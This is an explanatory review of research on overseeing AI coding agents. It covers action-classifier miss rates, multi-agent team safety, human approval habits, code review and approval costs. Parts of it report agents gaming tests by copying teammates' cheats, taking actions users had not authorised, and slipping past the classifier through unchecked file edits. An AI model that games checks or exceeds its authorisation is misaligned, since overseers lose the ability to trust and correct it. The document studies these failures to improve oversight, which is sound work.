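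### Why one classifier has such different miss rates

Claude Code's action classifier blocked 89 percent of clearly dangerous commands in Anthropic's comparison with human testers. In other tests, which used different versions of the classifier and different kinds of action, miss rates ranged from about 6 to 81 percent.

| Test | What the classifier had to stop | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
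| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted | 17% | 0.4%, measured on ordinary staff use |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | As above |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, all actions | Unauthorised actions in ambiguous tasks | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026, only actions the classifier saw | As above | 70.3% | 31.9% |
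| Anthropic, August 2026, before hardening | Artificial attacks written to defeat it | 12% | Not published |
| Anthropic, August 2026, after hardening | As above | 7% | Not published |

The improvement from 12 to 7 percent came from work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK. Apollo tested the classifier and shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which improved the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. The 7 percent figure includes the shared attacks, on which improvement is unsurprising. Apollo also tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the old one had caught.

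The improvement therefore seems to extend to new attacks of the same kind. But a classifier that blocked more of everything would also miss fewer attacks, so the improvement is hard to judge without the missing false alarm rate. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate in real use.

Ji and colleagues tested the March version on harder cases. They gave the agent 128 requests for routine technical tasks, such as cancelling a job or restarting a service. The user's intent was clear, but the request left some doubt about which items the agent could act on. The researchers then judged whether the user had authorised each of the 253 resulting changes.

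Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode stopped 27 of 142 unauthorised actions and let 115 through. Of those 115, 51 never reached the classifier, because Claude Code allows agents to edit files inside the project folder without a classifier check. Anthropic exempts these edits because programmers can review them later in their version history. In the test, agents often edited files when the usual command was unavailable, and these edits could have the same effect as the command. The classifier received 64 percent of the unauthorised actions and stopped 30 percent of those, or 19 percent of the total.

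Even among the actions that reached it, the classifier could not distinguish authorised from unauthorised ones. It stopped 30 percent of the unauthorised actions and 32 percent of the authorised ones. It seems to have reacted to other features of the action. It missed 94 percent of unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, compared with 78 percent when the request covered the widest group, and it raised more false alarms in high-impact environments. Broad scope and high impact are sensible grounds for caution, but they don't show whether the user had authorised the action.

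Ji and colleagues point out that their 81 percent result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. They wrote their tasks to probe the boundary of what a user had allowed, and ordinary work probably contains fewer such cases. An AI model also made the first judgements about what was authorised, and although people verified them, reasonable people could disagree about some ambiguous requests. Anthropic's 17 percent comes from only about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent.

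The 17 percent miss rate was also partly a design choice. The classifier has two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The quick first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 overreaching actions but raised false alarms on 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. Adding the slower second stage cut false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. Two human checkers face the same trade-off when both must object to stop an action. Anthropic's choice seems reasonable for routine coding, since a false alarm on every twelfth action would soon drive users to switch the classifier off. An agent with access to a hospital's records might need the stricter setting, which uses the first stage alone.

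### Checks within teams of agents

Having several agents discuss an answer is an old idea for catching errors. Huang and colleagues tested it with three copies of an early ChatGPT model that debated school maths problems. After two rounds, which took nine responses per problem, they scored 83 percent. That was better than a single answer, which scored 76.7 percent, but worse than taking the most common of nine separate answers, which scored 88.2 percent.

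Agents now divide up much larger jobs, and nobody may be checking the whole. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could meet both goals. In the test group, 28 of 100 patients had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each to meet the first goal. Even if it discharged the other 73 at $500 each, the average would be $1,445.

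The experiment compared a single agent doing the whole job with a team in which a manager agent divided the job among eight coding agents running on the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and 5 points or less for two less capable models. But in a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A good result for a single agent, or for a team on another task, is therefore weak evidence that a team will be safe.

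The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams tested the complete program and noticed dangerous results less often than single agents, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across the five models, the single agent caught a share of cases 24 percentage points higher than the team did. Once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

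More review did not consistently close the gap, whether each coder had its own reviewer, coders reviewed one another, or the manager reviewed everything. This was true even when the researchers instructed reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Making every coder personally responsible for safety did not work reliably either.

In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Teams then did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task with every model. The safety lead alone helped most of the models. The specification alone had a smaller effect and did not make agents test more, so it probably worked by making their individual decisions more cautious.

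This is good evidence that naming a safety lead can change what a team does, because the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. The explanation is less certain, partly because the AI model that labelled the behaviours in the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. Diffusion of responsibility also explained less of the gap in the news task. All the models came from Anthropic. The researchers treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the target, but a hospital with a fixed budget might choose a different balance, although it would presumably want to do so deliberately.

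A check can also work as intended and still leave the team worse off. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents worked on programming problems. Each problem included one test that expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told agents not to write code just to satisfy the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents working alone, 7 percent cheated, compared with 94 percent of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

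Vaid then had an AI reviewer decide what to accept, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them there still went on to cheat. The reviewer ran on the same model as the workers, so the model could detect cheating in other agents' code and still cheat.

How alarming that 34 percent is depends on how many agents would have cheated anyway. In an earlier experiment, 33 percent of agents in teams cheated before seeing any cheat when they were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Without that sentence in their instructions, only 4 of 68 did. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only the label on a cheat. Nearly every agent copied the cheat when it was labelled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labelled "rejected". One likely reason is that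 the rejected code still shows other agents how to pass the faulty test.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, but their timing mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, and 82 percent cheated if it showed that the system had. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but ended at 12 percent when they posted warnings.

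The effect varied greatly between models. All the OpenAI models that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The first 14 experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The cheating did not always last. When the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

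Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Removing rejected work from the shared record might also help, but Vaid leaves testing that to future research. Until then, a company whose agents learn from one another's work has reason to keep rejected work where only the reviewer can read it.

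## Records of how people oversee agents in daily use

In most of the experiments described so far, missing an error had little or no consequence for the participants. Usage records come from people working on their own code and data, and some cover millions of interactions. They can also show behaviour that an experiment would rule out, such as turning off all approval prompts.

However, nobody assigned these people to their settings at random, so those who approve everything may also differ in skill or in the tasks they give the agent. Records also usually show what a person decided but not whether the decision was right. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 coding-agent sessions for cases in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or wanted. They found 16,118, about 90 percent of which required extra effort and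 reduced trust rather than causing irreversible damage. But a case counted only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so a file deletion that nobody noticed would not appear in these figures. Such records therefore undercount the errors that people missed.

### What changes as people gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent. People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

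One reading is that people become careless and turn the prompts off to save time. Anthropic prefers the reading that people move from approving each action (a human in the loop) to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong (a human on the loop). Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt, so both figures would rise as people make this change.

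The rise in interruptions counts against the simplest version of the first reading, because people who had stopped watching would have little reason to interrupt more. But people often interrupt for reasons other than catching harmful actions. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent). In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

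The growth in auto-approval could also raise the average interruption rate by itself. Suppose sessions with and without auto-approval each have a fixed interruption rate and the same number of turns. Growth in auto-approval alone would then raise the average from 5 to 9 percent only if the rates were about 21 percent with auto-approval and 1 percent without it. That gap is very large, so experienced users probably also interrupt more within the same kind of session, but Anthropic has not published the separate rates.

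Users who reached 750 sessions were unusually heavy users and may have preferred auto-approval from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so these users averaged about five sessions a day. New users also began with approval prompts switched on, so part of the change may just be people finding the setting they wanted.

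Data from Anthropic's staff fit the idea that some of the trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the size of the improvement is uncertain, but it would be reasonable for people to intervene less if the agent needed less correction.

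Independent records show a different pattern of intervention. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5 percent of turns, a rate that stayed stable over the months of the study. They pushed back far more often after the agent had finished. After about 46 percent of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something was broken. Users who left nearly all the coding to the agent pushed back about as often as others.

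This suggests that in everyday use, people oversee agents much more by reviewing the output and complaining about it than by stopping the agent midway. The data don't contradict Anthropic's finding about experience, because Baumann and colleagues tracked interruptions by date, not by how long each person had used the agent. Their sample is unusual because about 16 percent of sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool, and sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely are often missing.

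Anthropic also had Claude classify about a million actions by agents that customers had built on its models. People seemed to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they did not. Only 0.8 percent of actions seemed irreversible. Singapore's framework includes irreversible actions among its triggers for human approval. If the 0.8 percent figure is roughly right, an organisation that used only that trigger would send people about 8 requests for every 1,000 actions.

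Anthropic concludes that rules requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Its records support the claim about friction, since so many people choose to avoid the prompts. The study did not measure how much harm occurred with and without approval, so it can't show whether such rules would make agents safer.

### Why people approve prompts and reject plans

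In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. It took this as a sign that many people approve prompts by reflex, though it acknowledged that most of the requests were probably safe.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 percent of actions if only 2 in every 1,000 were harmful. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding agent, Codex, to decide on actions outside the agent's restricted workspace. The reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests from OpenAI's staff, yet it refused 90.3 percent of artificial ones in which the agent overreached. Claude Code's users reject about three times as large a share of requests as this reviewer did in real use. The comparison shows that an approval rate reveals little about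 how careful a reviewer is. It doesn't show that Claude Code's users are more careful, because the two products request approval for different actions.

Rejections are also a poor measure of oversight. A user may refuse a command because it is slow or because they have changed their mind about the task. The evidence that people miss dangerous requests comes from tests that planted such requests, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. The 97 percent figure adds little to that evidence.

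A change in the approval rate is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported a rate of 93 percent in March 2026, and by August the share of rejected prompts had fallen by more than half. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad requests. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it counted prompts the same way both times.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do not simply agree to whatever appears on the screen. Plans are a natural place to disagree because they set out choices that users have opinions about. A user may care which feature the agent builds first but not which command it uses to search a folder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, estimates that people make about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent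 of those about how to do it.

Baumann and colleagues found a similar pattern in their independent logs. Handing over a plan made up only 0.1 percent of the agent's actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. People seem to pay attention when they can still easily change the direction of the work. This does not show that plan approval could replace approval of risky actions, because rejecting a plan for having the wrong priorities is different from spotting a danger in it.

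The settings people choose are more worrying than the approval rate. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent allow any program in a language such as Python, which is practically the same because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

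Trębacz and colleagues describe the same habits among people using Codex inside OpenAI, where a sizeable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second copy of the agent with no restrictions. Turning prompts off may be reasonable on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it, but the figures don't include how many of these sessions ran on one. The 97 percent figure can only describe people who still receive prompts. A company that requires approvals would have to find out how many of its staff have opted out of them, and perhaps lock the setting, which Claude Code lets administrators do.

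### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also used its records to compare how often serious harm occurred under manual approval and under auto mode's classifier. This is a rare attempt to measure outcomes as well as decisions.

For the comparison, Anthropic started with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. A score of 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, to separate harm the user requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

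Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained an action that scored at least 7 for severity and that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the mode with the lower share is not necessarily safer. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each contain serious unrequested harm. If the pipeline flags those 63 manual sessions along with 937 harmless ones, the rate among flagged manual sessions is 6.3 percent. If it flags the 63 auto mode sessions along with 2,562 harmless ones, the rate is 2.4 percent. The two modes would be equally dangerous, and the gap would come entirely from false alarms. Anthropic has not published how many sessions the pipeline flagged in each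 mode or what makes it flag one.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. If auto mode sessions are longer and contain more actions, each has more chances to go wrong, so a lower rate per session would understate auto mode's advantage.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional at the time. People who followed Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves would have kept manual approval for work on production systems, where a mistake is most likely to score 7 or more. Manual approval could then look worse because people used it for more dangerous work.

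Under manual approval, a person may not have approved every action. Many users had rules that automatically allowed whole classes of commands, and auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Some of auto mode's advantage could come from this suspension, even if its classifier were no better than a person at judging a request. A company whose staff have written such rules would still benefit from this suspension, but it could get the same benefit more simply by banning the rules.

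The grading also adds some uncertainty. When Tang and colleagues had a model rate the severity of damage in their coding sessions, it matched the experts' agreed answer only 64 percent of the time. Two experts rating the same cases separately agreed 71 percent of the time, so severity seems hard to judge from a transcript. Random grading errors would usually shrink a real gap rather than create a false one. Errors that depended on the mode would be more serious, for example if the model saw the classifier's blocks in the transcript and graded those sessions more leniently.

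This is weak evidence that the classifier prevents more harm than manual approval does. The experiment with testers deserves more weight, because people and the classifier judged the same commands. Anthropic could produce much better evidence by randomly assigning new accounts to the classifier or to manual approval, then grading a random sample of all their sessions.

### Rising approval in code review

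Records of code review cover a later check than permission prompts do. To change a shared program, an agent or a person submits a pull request, which someone else can review before the change becomes part of the program. The reviewer can approve it, ask for changes or only comment.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub over about seven months in 2025. The researchers compared each person's earliest reviews with their latest.

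| | Earliest reviews | Latest reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved the change (first and last tenth) | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes (first and last tenth) | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review (first and last tenth) | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review (first and last tenth) | 18.6 | 13.5 |
| Median delay before the review (first and second half) | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

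Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52 percent of people became more approving, 28 percent became less approving and the rest did not change.

Approval rates rose for agents' pull requests but fell for people's, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' pull requests in 30.7 percent of reviews, compared with 37.8 percent for pull requests by people in the same projects. By June, the rate for people had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the rate for agents was about 10 percentage points higher than that. This comparison does not follow the same reviewers from month to month, so a change in who was reviewing could explain some of the shift.

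Yu and colleagues consider three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserved more trust. They may have been overloaded, so that pull requests waited longer and reviewers eventually let them through. Or they may have got into the habit of approving and inspected the code less. The researchers favour habit, brought on by a growing workload, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 percentage points left 0.48 fewer comments per review, while those whose rate barely changed left about as many as before.

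The fall in comments is weaker evidence than it seems, because a reviewer who approves a change has less to comment on. If approvals never came with comments and all other reviews kept the same average number, the rise in approvals alone would cut the average from 1.01 to 0.81 comments per review, close to the observed 0.79. Some approvals do come with comments, so the rise probably explains only part of the fall. Better code would also lead to fewer comments.

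A follow-up on the same reviews makes the habit explanation less convincing. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, again found rising approvals, but reviewers' comments stayed about as long, specific and practical as before. Comments averaged 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers who had stopped reading closely would probably have written vaguer comments as well as fewer, although someone who skims most changes could still comment carefully on a few.

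The follow-up also suggests that companies can't easily detect tired reviewers from the language of their comments. Its best software for recognising a person's later comments scored 0.74 on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 0.71 for labelling every comment "late".

The longer delay doesn't settle the question because it is measured from the opening of the pull request to the review. It includes time the request spent in a queue, and the reviewer's reading time is unknown. A growing backlog would explain the longer delay, but if workload were the cause, approvals should also have been more common after longer delays, and they were not reliably so.

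The best argument against earned trust is that, in the first study's analysis, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date. If agents had simply improved, approvals should have risen with the date for everyone. However, the typical reviewer had done only 17 reviews, and each person's review count rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate. A developer who both assigns work to an agent and reviews it may also learn which tasks it handles well, get better code as a result, and be right to approve more of it.

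### Was the extra trust earned?

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of code quality. Without one, rising approval could mean either that the code improved or that reviewers let more mistakes through.

Later studies measured quality, though not for the same reviewers over time. For a related set of popular projects, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, counted how often someone had to fix a pull request within 30 days of its acceptance. They found such fixes for 3.68 percent of agents' accepted pull requests and 2.34 percent of people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). This makes it hard to justify approving agents' work more readily than people's, as reviewers were doing by June 2025. But more than 96 percent of accepted pull requests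 in both groups had no such fix, and the result doesn't show whether agents were getting better or worse.

It is also unclear how many of the faulty changes a person had approved. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4 percent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. In later data from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests without a review fell from over 50 percent to roughly 12 percent by February 2026, slightly below the 14 percent for people's. Projects therefore seem to be reviewing a larger share of agents' work than they used to, though individual reviewers may be approving more of it.

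Other measures of quality are less worrying. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that projects completely reversed Codex's changes within 90 days about half as often as people's. They reversed changes by another agent, Devin, about 1.3 times as often as people's. The rates for three other agents did not differ measurably from the rate for people. A reviewer who is right to trust one agent more over time could therefore be wrong to extend that trust to another.

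Developers who leave nearly all the coding to an agent may be accepting too much of its code. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, these developers kept 65 percent of the code the agent wrote, compared with 56 percent among developers who shared the writing with it. The researchers note that the agent's code might have suited the task better, or the developers might have looked at it less closely. A security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in these developers' code, compared with 0.15 when developers shared the work. This favours the second explanation, although the two groups may also have been building different kinds of software, and the scanner's warnings can be wrong.

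Researchers could get closer to an answer by combining the two kinds of record. For each reviewer, they could compare the share of early approvals that needed a later fix with the share of more recent ones that did. If the extra trust was earned, this share should stay level or fall as approvals rise. If it rises, reviewers are letting more faults through. A falling share would not prove that reviewers were still paying attention, because the agents may have improved and left fewer mistakes to miss. To measure attention directly, researchers would have to plant known faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

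## Surveys and interviews on how reviewers work and what review costs

A log can show that someone approved a command, but not whether that person was convinced, tired or late for a deadline, so researchers have to ask. Interviews and surveys can also reveal workarounds that logs don't record and how demanding reviewers find the work. They can't establish what share of errors reviewers catch, because people can't report errors they failed to notice.

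People don't judge their own attention reliably. In a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), 70.1 percent of software practitioners said they paid close attention to permissions, but only 47.7 percent said they read permission requests carefully. The two questions cover nearly the same habit, so the exact percentages in such surveys deserve little weight.

### Oversight before, during and after a run

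*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is based on interviews of about an hour each with 17 developers in July and August 2025. All used agents in their jobs, 12 of them daily. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers. A sample like this can show which practices exist but not how common they are.

The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. Some kept a list of things it must never delete or a file of standing instructions. Many drafted a plan with the agent and split the work into small pieces that they could test separately. If the plan repeatedly failed to address the actual problem, one developer wrote the crucial lines of code and let the agent do the rest.

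Most developers rarely watched the agent while it ran, beyond glancing at its log or noticing that a run was taking unusually long. Those who spotted a problem found it hard to redirect the agent, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Developers did most of their checking afterwards, by reading the changed code, running tests or asking another model for an opinion.

Salerno and colleagues' survey seems to contradict this, since 69.2 percent of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary. But someone who does so once a month could truthfully say that, and in Baumann and colleagues' logs, users interrupted only 4.5 percent of turns. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so they had little to watch.

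### Four shortcuts

The developers relied on shortcuts when reviewing finished work. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, not laziness. Agents produce a lot of code, and developers said they read it more slowly than their own. When they asked the agent for a correction, they felt they had to review everything again because it might have changed other parts.

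One shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it did. A developer who looked at the plan and the result said, "I don't care what it does in between." This shortcut would fail in a case like the aquarium task, where the plan was correct but the agent made up a price.

Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. This shortcut would have missed every hidden defect in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, because all of them had passed the required checks. Some interviewees recognised that relying on tests depends on the quality of the tests. If the agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

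Others skimmed the agent's work. One developer looked over the function names, then checked that the work matched the agent's stated reasons. A reviewer can find inconsistencies this way, but not a mistake that appears in both the reasons and the work.

Finally, people trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer used an agent to release a feature written in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This shortcut is the most worrying because a record would show a complete line-by-line review. Another developer gave two agents the same request and felt safer when they agreed, although Kim and colleagues' work on correlated errors suggests such agreement can be weak evidence.

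### Risk, deadlines and repeated approvals

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the answers to design their survey. They recruited 115 respondents through professional contacts, social media and online forums, so people with strong views on agents may be overrepresented. Of these, 107 answered the questions on permissions and oversight, which allowed multiple answers.

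| Answer | Share of 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| Check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Pay more attention when the work is important or risky | 70.1% |
| Check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| Sometimes reduce or skip review of the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
| Skim permission requests | 33.6% |
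| Have become less careful about requests over time | 33.6% |
| Pay less attention once an agent has proved reliable | 31.8% |
| Approve requests by default | 20.6% |

Most respondents say they save their attention for risky actions, as official guidance recommends. The interviews suggest that deadlines can keep them from doing so. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and releasing the code after testing it but reading none of it. An urgent repair to a live system is both risky and rushed, and the study can't show whether reviewers would check it carefully or skip the review.

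The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) examined changes that financial firms made to their computer systems in 2019. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, 1.5 percent of emergency changes caused an incident, compared with 1.6 percent of all changes. The FCA suggested that firms may have been more alert to the risk when making emergency changes. These figures suggest that urgent work need not be careless, at least in firms with established procedures for it.

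People's stated limits poorly predict which agent requests they will refuse. In the survey, 61.7 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 23.4 percent said they would never let it delete files. Yan's participants set similar limits beforehand, then often approved requests that broke them.

Past approvals can be just as misleading. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but, after seeing many similar requests, "stopped caring." Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating such approvals as a lasting preference. If a tired programmer approves twenty package installations in an evening and the software then stops requesting approval, later installations will go ahead without review because of decisions made while tired.

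Repeated approval can also reflect trust that the agent has earned, which is presumably how the 31.8 percent who relax after good performance see it. The survey did not ask people to explain particular approvals, so it can't show how often each explanation is right. A toolmaker could find out by showing users the permissions it has inferred from their clicks, at a time when they aren't busy, and counting how many they withdraw.

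Refusals are also ambiguous. One interviewee turned down several of an agent's requests, and the agent then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the limits. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing a single action and ruling out the whole approach.

### What surveys say about approval boards

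Software companies argued about the burden of approval long before they used agents. Many require a change advisory board, a committee outside the team, to approve significant changes before release. The best-known evidence against such boards comes from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* drew on almost 1,000 survey responses. Respondents whose organisations required approval by an outside board or senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be "low performers". Low performers typically released software between once a month and once every six months, and 46 to 60 percent of their changes caused problems that needed fixing.

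This is a correlation. Only 12 percent of respondents were low performers, so at 2.6 times that rate, at most about 31 percent of those with outside approval were. Low performers are also defined by speed and failures together, so the figure doesn't mean that boards cause 2.6 times as many failures. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate, but it gives no margin of error for that result, so a modest benefit remains possible. The executive summary goes further and states that heavyweight approval harms stability.

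The original reports also disagree about earlier research. The 2019 report describes heavyweight approval as "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which literally means that firms with more approval had lower failure rates. But Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* (2014), which it cites, found that outside approval greatly slowed delivery and had a negligible effect on failed changes. The 2019 wording is probably a slip. The 2014 result, from a survey with more than 9,200 responses, is the clearer statement of how approval boards seem to affect delivery speed and failed changes.

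Neither survey can establish that boards slow firms down. A firm may set up a board because it has had many failures, and DORA notes that organisations often respond to problems by adding approvals. DORA also recruited respondents through its own and its sponsors' contacts, so many were familiar with a style of software development whose advocates tend to dislike boards. Respondents described both the approval process and the performance of their own organisations, and frustration with one could have affected their answers about the other.

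These findings give limited support to critics of human approval for agents, because DORA did not compare review with no review. It recommends that another member of the team approve every change, with automated tests in support. Its current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, adds scrutiny for high-risk changes and warns that people far from a change may not understand its implications. A developer who approves the work of an agent they instructed is much closer to it than a board would be. Similarly, the survey in Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that sending every change to a board had no correlation with failure rates or availability, but effective change management in general was strongly correlated with better availability.

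The FCA also questioned what boards achieve. *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that boards approved over 90 percent of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and that some rejected none. However, only 3.8 percent of major changes caused an incident, so the high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, as it is for permission prompts. The FCA suggested that boards may work more like flight control than quality assurance, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FCA publishes multi-firm review on implementing technology change*. Scheduling changes so that they don't collide is useful, but a company that also wants its board to catch bad changes should test how well the board catches them.

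### More code to review

AI has since increased the amount of work waiting for approval. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the number of changes Spotify merged each month more than doubled, and the company reviewed its quality controls as a result. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for DORA's 2025 report. One finding, as Harvey summarises it in *DORA 2025* (2025), is that AI increases output but often reduces stability. This is again an association in survey data.

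DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI calls the extra work of checking AI-written code a "verification tax", according to the software company Kodus in *DORA 2026*. The report forecasts that productivity will dip for one to three months after adoption before it rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). Extra review is only one cause of the dip, because people are also learning new tools.

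Other surveys from October 2026 had similar findings. Teams surveyed by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, said reviews were under pressure (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery*). In a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent in a year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) adds that engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did. None of these figures measures hours spent on review. Heavier review could explain part of the fall in reported savings, but so could a different mix of respondents or a change in how long developers thought the work would have taken without AI.

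### Staffing one deployment

This example assumes a bank whose agents write all the changes to its systems. The firms in the FCA's review made an average of 35,000 changes each in 2019, according to King in *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents*. The FCA's figures imply that about 2,800 of each firm's changes were major. The example assumes that a careful review takes 10.8 minutes, the average time Dissanayake and colleagues' participants spent on a short function when they found and repaired its hidden defect. Real changes may take much longer. The example also assumes that a reviewer can read closely for four hours a day, 220 days a year, or 880 hours in total, and that each minute costs $1.

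| Policy | Reviews per year | Hours | Reviewers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person reviews every change | 35,000 | 6,300 | 7.2 | $378,000 |
| The same, but half the changes need a second review after correction | 52,500 | 9,450 | 10.7 | $567,000 |
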